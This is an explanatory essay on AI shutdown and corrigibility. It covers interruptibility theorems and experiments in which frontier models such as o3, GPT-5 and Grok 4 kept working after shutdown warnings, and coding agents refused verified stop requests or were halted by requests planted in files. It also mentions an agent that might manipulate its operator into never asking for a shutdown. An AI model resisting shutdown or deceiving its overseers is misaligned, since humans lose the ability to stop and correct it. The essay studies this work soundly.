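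Language-model agents therefore probably lack the feature that keeps interruptions from affecting what Q-learning learns. What they learn about stopping depends on whether stops occur in training and how graders score them. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for finishing a task, receives a stop message in half of its attempts, and ignores the message with probability q.

| Training | Average reward | Effect on q |
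| --- | --- | --- |
| graders reward only finished work | 0.5 + 0.5q | pushes it up |
| graders also give 1 for stopping when told, and 0 for carrying on | 1 − 0.5q | pushes it down |
| no attempt contains a stop message | does not depend on q | none directly |

In the last case, q depends on what the model carries over from other training, such as following instructions or persisting with hard tasks. This may be the usual case. Thorstad grants that current training may give models little experience of shutdown requests, and *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) lists training with interruptions as future work. If stops are rare in training, the bias that Orseau and Armstrong's theorems guard against has little chance to develop.

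### What the off-switch theorem would need

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its score becomes the reward. The agent earns this score whether or not the score matches what people wanted. In an assistance game, by contrast, the robot's payoff is the human's actual utility. Overman and Bayati (2025) mention in *The Oversight Game* that a possible advantage of assistance games over RLHF is that they explicitly model uncertainty about goals.

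A language model may still represent some doubt about what its user wants, and it may ask when an instruction is unclear. But the theorem also requires the agent to have roughly correct probabilities, treat a stop as evidence about its goal, and choose the move with the highest expected value to the human. Ordinary training does not directly target these properties, so nobody can assume that a model has them.

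Developers could also train deference directly. Clark describes Paul Christiano's idea that rewarding a model for deferring and penalising it for avoiding shutdown might make corrigibility a stable result of training. A model trained this way could defer without any uncertainty about human preferences.

| Result | Assumption | Language-model agents, by inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe interruptibility | the learner revisits every state and action without end | long conversations rarely repeat |
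| Safe interruptibility | forced actions do not affect the values it learns | training rewards whole attempts |
| Off-switch game | the robot's payoff is the human's utility | a grader's score stands in for it |
| Off-switch game | the robot has accurate probabilities over that utility | unknown |

A model may not meet the assumptions of either theorem, so neither theorem is refuted if the model resists shutdown or confirmed if it complies. Shutdown tests can still establish whether the model behaves as the theorems describe, even if their assumptions don't hold.

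### Shutdown during an unfinished task

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish ran the best-known test, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026). They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

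The rate of shutdown resistance depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. An explicit instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instruction said this applied even if shutdown interfered with the task, and to 2% when it gave shutdown priority over everything else.

Thorstad finds the first result unsurprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He also objects that this is one study of one task, with no harm at stake, and that the problem lies largely with Grok 4. The objection about Grok 4 is fair only for the runs that included an instruction to comply. Without that instruction, the three most capable models each resisted about nine times out of ten.

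*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 write-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, offers a rival explanation. The team rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version. They applied a stricter standard, counting any response other than immediately asking for the next problem as a failure.

| What the instructions told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compliance |
| --- | --- |
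| nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| a shutdown message may appear, and it should comply | 84% |
| shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| the same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| nothing in advance, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The last three versions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The team concluded that the models had received conflicting instructions and that it was unclear to them which took priority. The team did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, but thought this test was too sensitive to wording to detect one. Gemini's written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of its failures in the first version and 89% of its fewer failures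 in the second.

In the comments, a critic replied that clear instructions merely outweighed the reasoning that makes shutdown worth avoiding. A defender of the write-up argued that the results can be explained by a model avoiding shutdown to finish its assigned task, without having acquired a general tendency to preserve itself. The critic saw no important difference, because avoiding shutdown for the sake of a task is exactly what theorists had warned about. The box-sorting robot described at the start cuts its wire for this reason, without any wish to survive. The critic is therefore right that the problem can arise without an innate survival drive, but a clear instruction did remove it here, as the DeepMind team says.

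Benavoli and colleagues say that the models in the Schlatter experiment violate Russell's principles for assistance games. This seems a reasonable criticism of current training, but it is not evidence that a robot built on those principles would behave the same way.

### Stop requests inserted into recorded work

A maths test with an announced shutdown looks artificial, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, therefore start from records of agents doing other work. They cut a record short, insert a shutdown request and let a model respond. The model can stop, postpone, refuse or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from the authorised operator. Carrying on with the task also counts as non-compliance.

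Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on 50 records from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (sessions with real developers). They tested six kinds of request at ten points in each record, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

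In a smaller set of tests, the requests arrived as plain text, and the agent had no way to check them. In another set, Biyani and colleagues planted a request in a file or query result that the agent read during its task. The right response was to ignore that request.

| Model | Non-compliance, SWE-chat, with check | Non-compliance, Terminal-Bench, with check | Non-compliance, Terminal-Bench, no check | Stopped by a planted request |
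| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.1% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, the models that most reliably obeyed genuine requests were also the easiest to stop with a planted one. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) describes a similar dilemma for instructions in general: a model that never resists can be misused, but one that resists may be impossible to correct. The off-switch game explains this. If anyone could have written a request, it reveals little about what the operator wants, much as a shutdown by lightning reveals nothing, so ignoring it may be the better choice.

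Refusals after a successful check are harder to excuse. They made up 61% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench, but less than 1% of all tests in each collection. Some of these agents said they refused because their work was unfinished. Across all non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, agents put the task first in 26% and described it as nearly finished in 8%. In another 19%, they agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, so part of the measured non-compliance may be confusion about the options. A separate model assigned these labels, and an agent's stated reason may not be the cause of its behaviour.

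In all three collections, models complied most often with requests that cancelled the task. This fits DeepMind's finding that models comply once they have nothing left to finish. When the request warned that the agent had nearly used up its budget, some models treated it as a reason to hurry. Some failures to stop may also be mistakes in following a change of plan. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) reports that even capable web agents often keep acting on outdated assumptions after a user revises or withdraws a request.

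Using records from real developers made the tests harder to recognise as tests. Two other models rated how much the transcripts looked like evaluations. The SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.79, compared with 0.95 or more for the other two collections and 0.81 for transcripts of genuine use.

Biyani and colleagues note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would score as fully compliant. They also tested only software work and only goals given in the agents' instructions. The low rate for Grok 4.6 therefore does not show that xAI has fixed what Schlatter and colleagues found in Grok 4, in tests where the model could interfere with the shutdown itself.

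Even when an agent agrees to stop, other parts of the system may also keep running. The surrounding program often carries out the stop and informs the model afterwards. In a test described in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a user interrupted a 30-second command and the program immediately reported that it had aborted, but the command ran to the end in all three trials. *The Law of Stop* (2026) counts at least six places where someone can halt an agent, from the model to the power supply, and argues that no single one reliably stops the whole system. These failures do not arise from the agent's incentives, so neither theorem would prevent them.

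### Training an agent to ask

Overman and Bayati leave an existing agent unchanged and train a second layer that decides when to ask the human. At each step, this layer chooses "play" or "ask" while the human chooses "trust" or "oversee". The human can replace the agent's action or shut the agent down only if the layer chooses "ask" and the human chooses "oversee".

Their main theorem concerns a layer that switches from asking to acting in one state. If the switch does not reduce the agent's own expected reward, it cannot reduce the human's. The proof assumes that each side's value has a shared part Φ, called a potential, and a part that its own choices cannot affect:

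V_agent = Φ + A(human's policy) and V_human = Φ + B(agent's policy).

The switch leaves A unchanged, so the agent avoids a loss only if Φ does not fall. The human's value changes by the change in Φ plus the change in B. Overman and Bayati's ask-burden assumption is that B does not fall when the agent asks less often. This assumption could fail for a human who benefits directly from being asked, for example by learning from the questions.

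The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the two sides the same reward, but the theorem is then trivial, because anything good for one is equally good for the other. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward with a large penalty for unsafe actions and smaller ones for asking and overseeing. In their first experiment, the penalty was 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If oversight always prevents the unsafe action and doesn't otherwise reduce the reward, asking and overseeing raise the expected reward whenever the risk of an unsafe action exceeds 0.2/50, or 0.4%.

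In that experiment, an agent crossed a grid on which lava had appeared since its training. The simulated human could recognise lava but did not know the way to the goal, so it corrected the agent with a random safe move. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, with both sides intervening about 28% of the time. The second experiment used 144 simulated tasks with email, payments and similar tools, 30 of them held back for testing. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model learned the two roles, so no real person took part. Over ten training runs, the agent asked on average in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones.

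The results show that a language model can learn to defer selectively without any uncertainty about human preferences. The theory alone does not guarantee this outcome. Asking is wasted if the human never oversees, and overseeing is wasted if the agent never asks, so "always play, always trust" is also an equilibrium. The general guarantee that training converges to some equilibrium does not rule it out. The designers also have to specify which actions are unsafe. If they forgot to list blocking a fire exit, asking about it would bring only a penalty, and the agent would learn to block the exit without asking.
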